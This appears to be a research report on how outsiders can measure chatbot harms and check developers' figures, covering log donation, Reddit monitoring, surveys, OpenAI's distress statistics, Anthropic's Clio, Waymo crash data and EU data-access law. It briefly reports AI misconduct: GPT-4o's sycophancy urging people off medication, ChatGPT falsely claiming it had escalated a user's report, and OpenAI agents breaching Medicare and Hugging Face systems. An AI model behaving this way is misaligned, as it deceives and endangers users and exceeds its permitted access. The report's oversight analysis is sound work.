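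Who runs the scheme matters too. A developer can investigate a report in its own logs and fix the problem, but it can also ignore the results or keep them private. A hospital that buys an AI note-taking tool could notice that it often makes mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, and demand a fix. An outside charity is the most independent but must rely on publicity or legal pressure. It may also struggle to find long-term funding or to weed out organised campaigns of false reports. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

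In April 2025, social media briefly served as a way to monitor harm from a deployed model. OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, without recognising that the new version was dangerously sycophantic. Users posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. By 29 April, about a week after the complaints began, OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts crudely aggregated the complaints by showing that many people had the same problem.

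The episode shows that outsiders can detect a harm quickly without access to logs, but this one was unusually easy to detect. It affected nearly everyone at once, and screenshots of the absurd flattery were funny enough to spread. Some users provoked the worst answers on purpose, so the number of posts didn't show how many people were harmed. Around the same time, Reddit users were describing relatives and partners who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. National magazines covered their stories, but OpenAI made no comparable response at the time. A formal reporting scheme would be most useful for slow harms like these, which affect fewer people and are hard to show in a screenshot.

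### Tracking public posts

People also discuss chatbots online without meaning to report anything. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 137,154 posts by 89,346 users of Reddit's main ChatGPT forum, from December 2022 to November 2025. A program sorted the posts into 128 topics without instructions on what to look for. The researchers discarded topics that were too vague or irrelevant, had an AI model label the posts, and checked whether any topic became more or less common around twelve major OpenAI releases.

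Two topics, using ChatGPT for therapy and feeling attached to it, began to grow when OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. To test whether anyone could have noticed at the time, the researchers fed the posts in date order to a monitoring program called PuLSE. It raises an alert when there is strong evidence that a topic's share of new posts is more than 5% above its past level (for example, above 2.1% if it used to be 2%). The researchers set the overall risk of a false alert at 10%. The earliest alert about therapy would have come on 29 October 2024, nearly six months before the sycophancy episode.

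The result is impressive for a method that uses only public data, but hindsight may have helped. The researchers chose to track therapy after it had become a public concern. The program's first set of topics, based on posts up to March 2023, never produced an alert about therapy. A monitor working in 2024 would have needed both a good set of topics and a reason to watch therapy.

The alert was also about use, not harm. About a fifth of the posts about therapy described a positive effect on the user's life. Someone would have had to read the posts or talk to the people who wrote them to find out whether anything was wrong.

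The posts also don't show how many people use ChatGPT in this way. Therapy and attachment together account for about 3.5% of the posts, but people post about what seems new or upsetting, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, white and educated. Posts about programming became rarer, perhaps because using ChatGPT to write code no longer seemed remarkable.

A topic's share of forum posts can be very different from its share of use. OpenAI's researchers classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as about companionship or social and emotional issues. But in the week after GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30% of the forum's complaints about the change involved emotional support or attachment. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign of how much these uses matter to people. That seems right, and a count of messages would miss it.

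Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), whom Dai and colleagues cite, also found that emotional use was growing in donated ChatGPT logs from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their participants may not be typical either, but they are unlikely to be unusual in the same ways as people who post on Reddit, so the second source makes the trend more convincing.

### Searching incident databases

Researchers can search public incident databases for a product or a type of harm and then go to the original reporting. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor automatically collects news stories from around the world. The MIT AI Risk Repository adds categories to the AI Incident Database's entries.

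Incident databases can reveal that a kind of harm has happened, including harm from systems that most people never use directly. For instance, one entry in the AI Incident Database concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition despite a ban. But the entry covers only what the police did, so it can't show how often the software identifies the wrong person.

### Asking a sample of the public

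A population survey includes people who never donate a log, fill in a form or post online, so it can estimate what share of the whole population uses AI in a given way. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults whose make-up matched the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. About 8% did so every week and 4% every day. The respondents were also taking part in an experiment on AI, so people who avoid AI may be underrepresented.

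These figures measure use, and most of the people counted may not have been harmed. A survey of this size could measure a harm that affected several per cent of adults, such as losing money after following a chatbot's advice, but not one that affected only 0.15%.

The wording of a survey question can also change the result. Moore and colleagues cite surveys of American teenagers in which 13% said they used generative AI for emotional support and 52% said they regularly used AI for companionship. Both figures can be true, but a campaigner could choose either to describe teenagers' emotional reliance on AI. Repeating the same question is a better way to measure change. For example, the Reuters Institute's annual survey found that the share of people using chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026.

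### Testing whether the chatbot caused the harm

An experiment can help separate harm that a chatbot causes from illness that would have happened anyway. If researchers randomly assign participants to a clingy chatbot or a neutral one, a later difference between the groups is probably due to the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar experiment, using a model they could adjust to seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly.

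They also rated 100 leading models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be more relationship-seeking. Without the developer's logs, outsiders can combine experiments that test how a behaviour affects people with repeated ratings of new models that show whether it is becoming more common. They can use donated logs to identify behaviours to test, such as a model claiming to be sentient.

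Researchers cannot ethically run experiments that try to make participants psychotic or suicidal. They can test milder effects, such as loneliness or dependence, but a chatbot that makes most people slightly lonelier might not be the one that causes a crisis in a few. To study the most severe harms, outsiders may have to combine detailed case histories with comparisons between harmed and unharmed users.

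| Method | Finding cases | Prevalence | Causation | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Good for failures that the questions cover | Gives an error rate for the chosen questions, not for users | Shows what the chatbot said, not its effect on people | Good if researchers repeat the same questions |
| Donated logs | Very good; preserve the exact words | Poor; donors aren't typical | Shows the order of events, but needs a comparison group | Fair if similar people keep donating |
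| User reports | Good, including for unexpected harms | Poor; most cases may go unreported | Weak; relies on memory and opinion | Useful for early warning, but sensitive to publicity |
| Public posts | Good for experiences people want to share | Poor; posts don't match use | Weak; shows only that a change followed a release | Good for early warning |
| Incident databases | Good for harms that reach the news | Poor | Depends on the investigation behind each entry | Poor; press coverage changes |
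| Population surveys | Poor for rare harms | Good for common uses and common harms | Weak without an experiment | Good if the wording stays the same |

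## What do developers publish about harm, and who can check it?

Outsiders can rarely estimate how common a chatbot harm is, so public debate mostly relies on rates that developers choose to publish. Readers usually can't check these rates. Driverless cars are the main exception, because US companies must report crashes to a regulator that publishes the reports.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

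In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of distress in a given week.

| | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of possible planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs) | 0.01% (possible signs) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (the same) |

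Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user rates for suicide and emotional reliance into about 1.2 million people each. The two totals can't be added together because some users show more than one kind of distress. The 0.15% user rate for suicide includes only people who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message rate includes even messages that hinted at suicidal thoughts. The share of users with any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher, but OpenAI didn't publish it.

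To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, defining the signs of each kind of distress. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions, and an automated system flagged real user conversations that matched them. OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that, because such cases are so rare, small differences in method could change the estimates significantly.

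An outsider can at least check whether the two columns are consistent with each other. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, reports about 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users in July 2025. At the published rates for psychosis or mania, that would mean 1.8 million messages a week from 490,000 users, or between three and four messages each. For emotional reliance, it would be about five each. These numbers are believable, but a classifier that flagged the wrong people could also produce them.

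To go further, outsiders would need the full taxonomies, the number of conversations examined, a margin of error and the classifier's error rates, none of which the post includes. Without the error rates, they can't correct for classifier error. Georgetown Law (2025) also criticised OpenAI for not committing to regular updates and questioned how independent its clinicians were.

Little is public about the staff who read flagged conversations. A Pulitzer Center story describes a small team that can't keep up. It features a reviewer, Sarah, who used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In 2025 OpenAI said that its reviewers could refer threats against others to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. The company has not published the share of flagged conversations that a person reads, so the size of the backlog is unknown.

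Users can't rely on the chatbot to alert these reviewers. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) examined more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a user it had convinced that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks asked to report this to OpenAI, ChatGPT falsely said it was escalating the conversation for review.

Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, also found that the company's own safety classifiers repeatedly flagged the chatbot's messages to Brooks. He could run the classifiers because OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had published them for an earlier study of emotional use. An outsider with a published classifier and a donated log can see what the classifier would have detected, but not whether OpenAI was running it on live conversations at the time or what the company did with the results.

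### The claimed improvement

OpenAI also said in the October post that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards. The evidence came from live traffic, clinicians' ratings and automated tests.

| | Live traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o | Automated test, August's GPT-5 → update |
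|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% fewer bad responses | 39% fewer | 27% → 92% acceptable |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 52% fewer | 77% → 91% acceptable |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 42% fewer | 50% → 97% acceptable |

The clinicians found smaller improvements, but they compared the update with an older model and judged only difficult conversations, so their results don't show that OpenAI exaggerated. The automated tests also used difficult cases, and OpenAI warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the tests' error rates don't represent average traffic.

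The live-traffic figures are the most relevant to users, but they are also the hardest to interpret because OpenAI didn't publish the rates before and after. A 65% reduction could mean that bad responses fell from 20% to 7%, or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave 20 times as many bad responses as the second. Better responses also wouldn't necessarily reduce the share of users in distress, since many people would be distressed whatever the chatbot told them.

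Before OpenAI published the post, Adler warned that companies' disclosures would tend to suggest they had the problem under control, Raicu recounts in *About Chatbot Psychosis*. Raicu points out that the post's subtitle is about the improvement. In a *New York Times* opinion article the day after the post, Adler objected that OpenAI had given no rates from earlier months for comparison. This is the most useful criticism of the figures, because monthly rates from early 2025 could have shown whether signs of delusion became more common after the sycophantic update that April. OpenAI may still have the conversations needed to calculate those rates.

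Platformer hoped for new data within six months to a year. OpenAI has since published several related posts, but none of them updates the rates:

- OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, covers new features and lawsuits.
- OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, reports internal tests. In long conversations involving suicide or self-harm, safe responses "improved by 50%", which could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.
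- OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), from September, presents an open test of chatbot responses that outsiders can use, developed with more than 80 mental health experts.

Others therefore keep using the old rates. In August 2026 NPR multiplied 0.15% by 900 million users to get 1.35 million people a week. With the more than one billion users OpenAI reported in September, the same calculation gives at least 1.5 million. The increase comes entirely from the number of users, because the rate still dates from 2025.

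Outside evidence about the responses is better. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation, tested 77 versions of AI systems in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to stories and roleplay about suicide. This supports OpenAI's claim that its chatbot improved, but doesn't confirm the size of the improvement.

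OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the programming interfaces that most evaluators test. These arrangements address a weakness of outside tests, but they depend on the companies' goodwill.

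### Teenagers and parental alerts

OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, shows that accurate figures can reveal little about harm. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), average use was under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% of teenagers used the chatbot for more than three hours without a break. A small share of teenagers could still use it very heavily without raising the average much, and 2% could be a lot of teenagers. OpenAI also reported that in nearly half of conversations with a reminder to take a break, the user paused or stopped within five minutes. If users pause or stop that soon just as often without a reminder, this figure is not evidence that reminders work.

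The same day, Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews children's media, published contrary evidence about ChatGPT for Teens, a version that is supposed to alert parents to dangerous chats. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* describes tests of more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, but no alerts arrived. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

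OpenAI replied that alerts could take hours to become active after parents and teenagers linked their accounts, so most of the testing might have ended too soon. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI's records should show when alerts became active on each account and whether its software flagged the messages. If the testers consented, OpenAI could publish these records to settle the dispute without violating anyone's privacy, since the testers own the accounts and wrote the messages.

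### Reports of rogue agents

OpenAI has been more forthcoming about individual incidents involving agents, which are AI systems that carry out computer tasks on their own. By mid-October 2026, it had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, mostly from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

In one of the most serious incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. Nobody told the Australian government until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An intrusion usually leaves traces on the victim's computers, so the victim can check the developer's account, whereas outsiders can't check what a developer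 says about a private chat. But those traces are easiest to examine soon after the event, so a three-month delay makes this check harder.

Readers can't calculate a rate from the 19 cases without knowing how many tasks agents performed, and the cases don't show how many victims there were. Geo News reports that OpenAI alerted more than 100 groups about rogue agent activity, and one incident could affect several of them.

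A detailed incident report can also leave out what outsiders most want to know. During a security test, an OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, published another with the research group Redwood Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. This text can help readers judge whether a model misunderstood its instructions or knowingly ignored them.

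According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's report also contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. Journalists have reported some of it. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed warnings to executives months before the incidents, and that the executives told them testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time.

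### Summaries of private conversations

Anthropic has a way of publishing information about people's conversations with Claude without showing them to anyone. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Clio*. The system works in four steps:

1. A Claude model reads each conversation and summarises one aspect of it, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other private details.
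2. Another program converts the summaries into lists of numbers, giving similar summaries similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together.
3. Claude writes a title and description for each group, and arranges the groups under broader headings.
4. The system removes groups with too few users, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify someone.

Anthropic's analysts can then see, for example, that many people want help building websites. They can also find problems that no single conversation would reveal. With Clio, they found a network of accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines.

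Anthropic later used Clio in *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), which classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal in this sense. The figure doesn't measure how many of those conversations caused harm.

Outsiders can check parts of the method. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Other researchers could repeat this kind of test, or run a similar system on WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. But they can't verify the 2.9% figure, because they can't see which conversations Claude put in the group or wrongly left out.

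Success with common topics is also weak evidence about rare harms. A group of a few dozen conversations may be too small to pass the privacy filter, and a harmful conversation may end up in a harmless group. Brooks's delusions, for example, involved supposed discoveries about internet security, so a short summary of his conversations might have been grouped with summaries of ordinary requests for technical help.

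An outsider could test Clio by writing several hundred conversations that show a particular harm and having Anthropic mix them into the real ones. If Clio put only half of them in a relevant group, readers would know that it could miss a lot. Water laboratories similarly add a known amount of a pollutant to a sample and check how much their instruments detect. Nobody would have to read a real user's conversation, but Anthropic would have to show the outsider how Clio classified the planted ones.

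### Crash reports for driverless cars

Outsiders can study driverless car crashes in the US because a regulator requires companies to disclose them. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes if an automated driving system was active within 30 seconds of impact. Companies must report serious crashes within days and most lesser ones monthly. NHTSA publishes the reports for anyone to download, with details such as the location, the injuries and what the car hit.

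Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold some details as confidential business information, including the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. Tesla has withheld the descriptions of crashes involving its robotaxis, while Waymo generally lets NHTSA publish its own. Without a description, a reader may know that a car hit a cyclist but not which of them ran the red light.

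Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The comparison depends on Waymo's crash count, Waymo's mileage and the human crash rate.

Outsiders can compare the crashes with NHTSA's data and often with police reports. NHTSA's crash-reporting order doesn't require mileage, so most of the mileage data comes from Waymo, but a moderate error wouldn't change the result much. If Waymo had overstated its miles by 10%, the reduction in crashes would be about 80% instead of 82%. Its cars would be no safer than human drivers only if it had overstated its miles more than fivefold.

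The human rate involves more judgement. Waymo's researchers start with public data on police-reported crashes and total driving, then adjust for where their cars drive. They also add unreported crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without these added crashes, the reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%. An outsider who doubts the 32% can substitute another number and recalculate the reduction, which nobody can do with OpenAI's classifier.

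Insurance records provide another check. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo et al., 2024) compared liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with the insurer Swiss Re's data on human drivers. Waymo had 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. The study wasn't independent, because Waymo staff took part, but an injured person has a strong reason to file a claim whether or not Waymo reports the crash.

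Waymo's figure is still an average over all its driving, so it can't show how the cars perform on a new type of road or after a software update. Companies may also withhold some details, including the software version. But the figure is much stronger than any that developers have published about chatbots, mainly because it uses data Waymo doesn't control.

### Two warnings from social media

Outsiders might not get a reliable picture even if developers gave academics more data. In 2018 Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, a project set up to give academics access without letting the company control their findings. One large dataset showed how users viewed and shared links. Researchers used it to study misinformation for more than a year before discovering that it was missing data on about half of Facebook's American users.

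According to *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (Alba, 2021), the missing half were users who had not engaged with enough political pages to reveal their leanings. Any study that treated the remaining users as typical Americans was therefore likely to overstate the public's interest in politics. Facebook apologised and blamed a technical error.

Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the mistake when he compared the dataset with Facebook's separate report on its most widely viewed content and the numbers didn't match. No one could have found the error from either source alone, and academics had no access to the original records. AI companies could make similar errors easier to find by publishing figures that overlap, such as total users and users by country.

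The other warning comes from studies of the 2020 US election on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research but did not pay the outside academics for their time. The academics had the final say over the published papers, while Meta's employees handled the raw data. The academics also registered their plans in advance so that neither side could change the analysis to get a preferred result.

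Michael Wagner, an academic who observed the project as its independent rapporteur, assessed it in *Independence by permission* (2023). He considered the research rigorous but didn't recommend the collaboration as a model, because Meta had shaped the agenda and the academics relied on Meta's staff to explain what data existed. He concluded that independence by permission "is not independent at all". The same objection applies to AI evaluators such as Transluce when they depend on special access, even if their work is good.

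One of the studies, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), was later disputed. Guess and colleagues replaced some users' usual feeds with posts in chronological order for three months. These users' political attitudes hardly changed, but they saw more content from untrustworthy sources, so the usual algorithm appeared to limit exposure to such content.

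But partway through the experiment, Meta introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi and colleagues (2024) estimated that these measures cut the share of misinformation in ordinary feeds by roughly a quarter. The experiment still compared the two feeds as they were at the time, but it is poor evidence about Facebook in a normal month because the usual algorithm was stricter than normal.

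AI developers change their products even more often. A study of ChatGPT that spanned an unannounced update could end up comparing two different chatbots, even if nobody falsified any data.

### What a checkable figure needs

If OpenAI repeated its estimate that 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and wanted others to be able to check it, it should start by publishing the full definition, with invented examples of borderline cases, so that outside clinicians could try applying it. It should also publish the number of users examined, the number flagged, how many of those flags human reviewers confirmed, and how many cases they found among users the classifier hadn't flagged. It should report how many conversations it couldn't examine, such as deleted ones, because English water companies' "no-flow" results showed the danger of treating missing measurements as favorable results.

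OpenAI should also publish the exact dates the figure covers and list any changes to the model, the classifier and the rules for counting users. When it improves its classifier, it should run the old and new versions on the same week's conversations. If the old version gives 0.15% and the new one 0.20%, and the new one gives 0.16% a year later, the rate has fallen by a fifth, but someone comparing only the published 0.15% and 0.16% would think it had risen. OpenAI warned in 2025 that its future figures might not be comparable with past ones, and running both versions would largely fix that problem.

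OpenAI could publish its definitions, counts, dates and overlapping measurements without showing anyone users' conversations. That would be much easier than arranging an independent check, but it would not prove that the company had reported its numbers honestly. To check that, someone the company doesn't choose or pay would have to draw a random sample from the complete logs, label it inside the company's secure systems and publish the result without needing permission. They would also need to know enough about the logs to notice if half the users were missing. Courts can order some disclosure, but no AI developer has yet agreed to a check like this on its harm figures.

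## What rights do outsiders have to developer-held data?

When a developer won't let outsiders check its logs, they need a legal right to the data. The most promising is Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which lets independent researchers request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. It will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. But the procedure for requesting internal data opened in October 2025, and regulators had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026.

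### How Article 40 works

The DSA's strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, once the European Commission has designated them. Article 40, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives researchers two kinds of access.

| | Article 40(12) | Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
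| Data | Whatever is publicly accessible on the service | Non-public data that the company holds |
| Who can use it | Independent researchers, including those at charities | Vetted researchers at research organisations |
| Who decides on a request | The company, under the Commission's supervision | A national regulator |
| Purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU | The same, or assessing the company's measures against those risks |

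"Systemic risks" is a broad term. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), from the European Commission's research service, lists illegal content, threats to elections and serious harm to physical or mental well-being, among others. A study of chatbots and suicide should therefore qualify.

To become a vetted researcher, an applicant must meet seven conditions:

1. belong to a research organisation;
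2. be independent of commercial interests;
3. disclose who funds the research;
4. be able to keep the data secure and protect personal information;
5. show that the research needs the data, and no more data than it asks for;
6. use the data only for the purposes that Article 40(4) allows;
7. commit to publishing the results free of charge.

The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides on researchers' applications for data. OpenAI's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, would decide on applications for ChatGPT data. Researchers can apply through their own country's regulator, but its assessment is only advisory. The deciding regulator has 80 working days (about four months) and can take longer if it explains why. If it approves an application, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that specifies the data and how the researchers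 will see them.

The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, which it can do only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. The company must propose an alternative, and the regulator has another 15 days to decide. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says commercial concerns may justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal. Privacy isn't a ground for asking for changes because the regulator should have dealt with it before sending the request.

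A company that thinks the researchers are not entitled to any data may have to go to court. According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, it may need to use Irish appeal routes as soon as it receives the reasoned request, and the deadlines are short.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lets researchers ask for much more than posts or messages. Its examples include what individual users saw and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a product to different groups of users. A/B tests could be especially valuable for studying chatbots. Suppose OpenAI gave a new model to a million randomly chosen users while another million kept the old one, and the company's classifier then flagged 900 users of the new model for possible psychosis, against 700 users of the old one. A gap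 that large would almost never arise by chance, so the new model would be the likely cause, unless the classifier was just reacting to the new model's different writing style. Outside researchers couldn't ethically set up such an experiment, but they could ask for the results of one that the company had already run.

Researchers would first have to know that the test existed. Companies are supposed to publish catalogues of their data, and researchers can also ask for data that the catalogues leave out. In *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Bruns (2026) reports that Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial.

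### Does it cover ordinary chat?

The Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026. The DSA has no category for chatbots, but ChatGPT can search the web, and 159.1 million people in the EU use this feature, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). A newly designated service has four months to comply (EDPB, *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026), so the new duties start in January 2027.

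It is unclear whether those duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search for anything. Before the designation, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that ChatGPT fits the DSA's definition of a search engine because the definition covers results "in any format", not just lists of links. That is a good argument about answers based on a web search, but someone who spends weeks telling ChatGPT about a divorce is not using a search engine in any normal sense.

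Vermeulen and Lemoine make a case for a broader reading. The designation doesn't appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and the DSA requires a company to assess risks from its service and "its related systems", which could include the chat function. But they also point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, not its private messaging. OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat resembles private messaging.

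The answer matters a great deal for mental health research. If a user asks ChatGPT for a crisis line's phone number and it searches the web, that exchange is probably covered. But a narrow reading would exclude the whole history of a user who confides suicidal thoughts every night if ChatGPT never searches. Researchers would then have a sampling frame that left out many of the conversations they most wanted to study, and they couldn't use it to check OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of all weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. A request for chats without web searches may finally settle the question, perhaps in an Irish court.

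Even on the broad reading, Article 40(12) will give researchers little data about ChatGPT, since private conversations aren't publicly accessible. It might cover conversations that users have published as web pages. Article 40(4) therefore matters more for chatbots, but it has the weaker record. It also doesn't apply to chatbots that the Commission hasn't designated, so researchers couldn't use it to compare ChatGPT with Claude.

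### Requests for internal data

Researchers had filed 49 applications for non-public data by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most concerned social media. The next day, Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reported that, according to a Commission official, nobody had obtained access yet, though regulators were getting closer. On 16 September, Weller told a conference that regulators still hadn't approved any applications.

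By 16 September 2026, AlgorithmWatch had probably requested data from Google but not received them. The Berlin non-profit wants to know whether Google's AI summaries stop people from visiting news sites. Its *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* reports only that it filed a request in the first week of the new procedure, and Weller said on 16 September that regulators had not approved anyone. However, Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote on 4 September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access as a vetted researcher.

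In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how they and a colleague at two Dutch universities asked for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the online portal opened, and the Irish regulator rejected their application on 19 February 2026. It found that they had failed five of the seven conditions: affiliation, independence, security, the need for the data, and the plan for publishing results.

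All three applicants worked full time at universities, so affiliation should have been easy to prove. But their documents weren't in English or Irish, the languages the Irish regulator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi accept much of the blame and note that they applied before the regulators had published much guidance. Their experience suggests that the procedure is demanding, not that regulators are hostile to research. They now advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This may be good advice, but a small charity has few such staff.

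### Requests for public data

Article 40(12) has applied since 2023. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, including €40 million for breaking this article by failing to give researchers proper access to public data. According to Marsh and Seiling (2026) in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, the Commission found that X interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, handled applications badly, set low limits on the amount of data, and banned researchers from scraping public posts (collecting them with automated tools).

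For the first five months, X had no defined process for assessing applications and approved none. Its acceptance rate in May 2024 was 4.7%. X told the Commission that three employees worked on applications, all part-time. It objected that the data were confidential, but it sold equivalent access to anyone for $5,000 a month.

X has since promised to screen applications faster, charge researchers nothing and drop its contractual ban on scraping by eligible researchers. It has six months from July 2026 to make the changes, and an outside audit will follow. The board of national regulators that advises the Commission called the plan insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points.

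Researchers can sometimes go to court for data instead of waiting for the Commission. Democracy Reporting International, a non-profit in Berlin, wanted public posts from X to study attempts to manipulate Hungary's 2026 election. X refused, and on 17 February 2026 a Berlin appeal court ordered it to provide the posts until the end of June, with no limit on quantity. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by people who work for the winning side, explains the three most useful parts of the ruling. The court held that researchers can enforce Article 40(12) themselves, that they can sue where they are based instead of in Ireland, and that an organisation can count as a researcher.

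The ruling doesn't bind other German courts or courts elsewhere in the EU. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary updated that October, notes that EU case law has not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA in court. The Berlin case also concerned only public posts. A researcher who wants access to private conversations still has to persuade a regulator first.

Companies can grant researchers access and still leave out much of the data that matters. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) describes an audit of the research tools that Meta and TikTok provide. The researchers set up test accounts during two election campaigns, recorded every post they were shown, and then searched for the same posts with the research tools. Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts had too few followers.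 Between 18% and 23% of the TikTok posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken TikTok's rules. TikTok's tool also provided only 32 of the 186 pieces of information that TikTok's website sent to the browser with each post. It left out labels from TikTok's moderators, among other things.

Data on chatbots could have similar gaps. If OpenAI left deleted chats and closed accounts out of a research dataset, the most serious cases might be missing. Researchers could check by holding a few hundred conversations through ordinary accounts, deleting some, and looking for all of them in the dataset. This would only work if OpenAI didn't know which accounts belonged to the researchers.

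### What governments can see

Regulators usually have stronger rights to data than researchers do. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, demanded large amounts of data from TikTok, X and Meta on how they moderate harmful content. The companies challenged the demand in the High Court and lost in October 2026 (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide 'vast' amounts of data to Ofcom*). The public will benefit directly only if Ofcom publishes what it learns.

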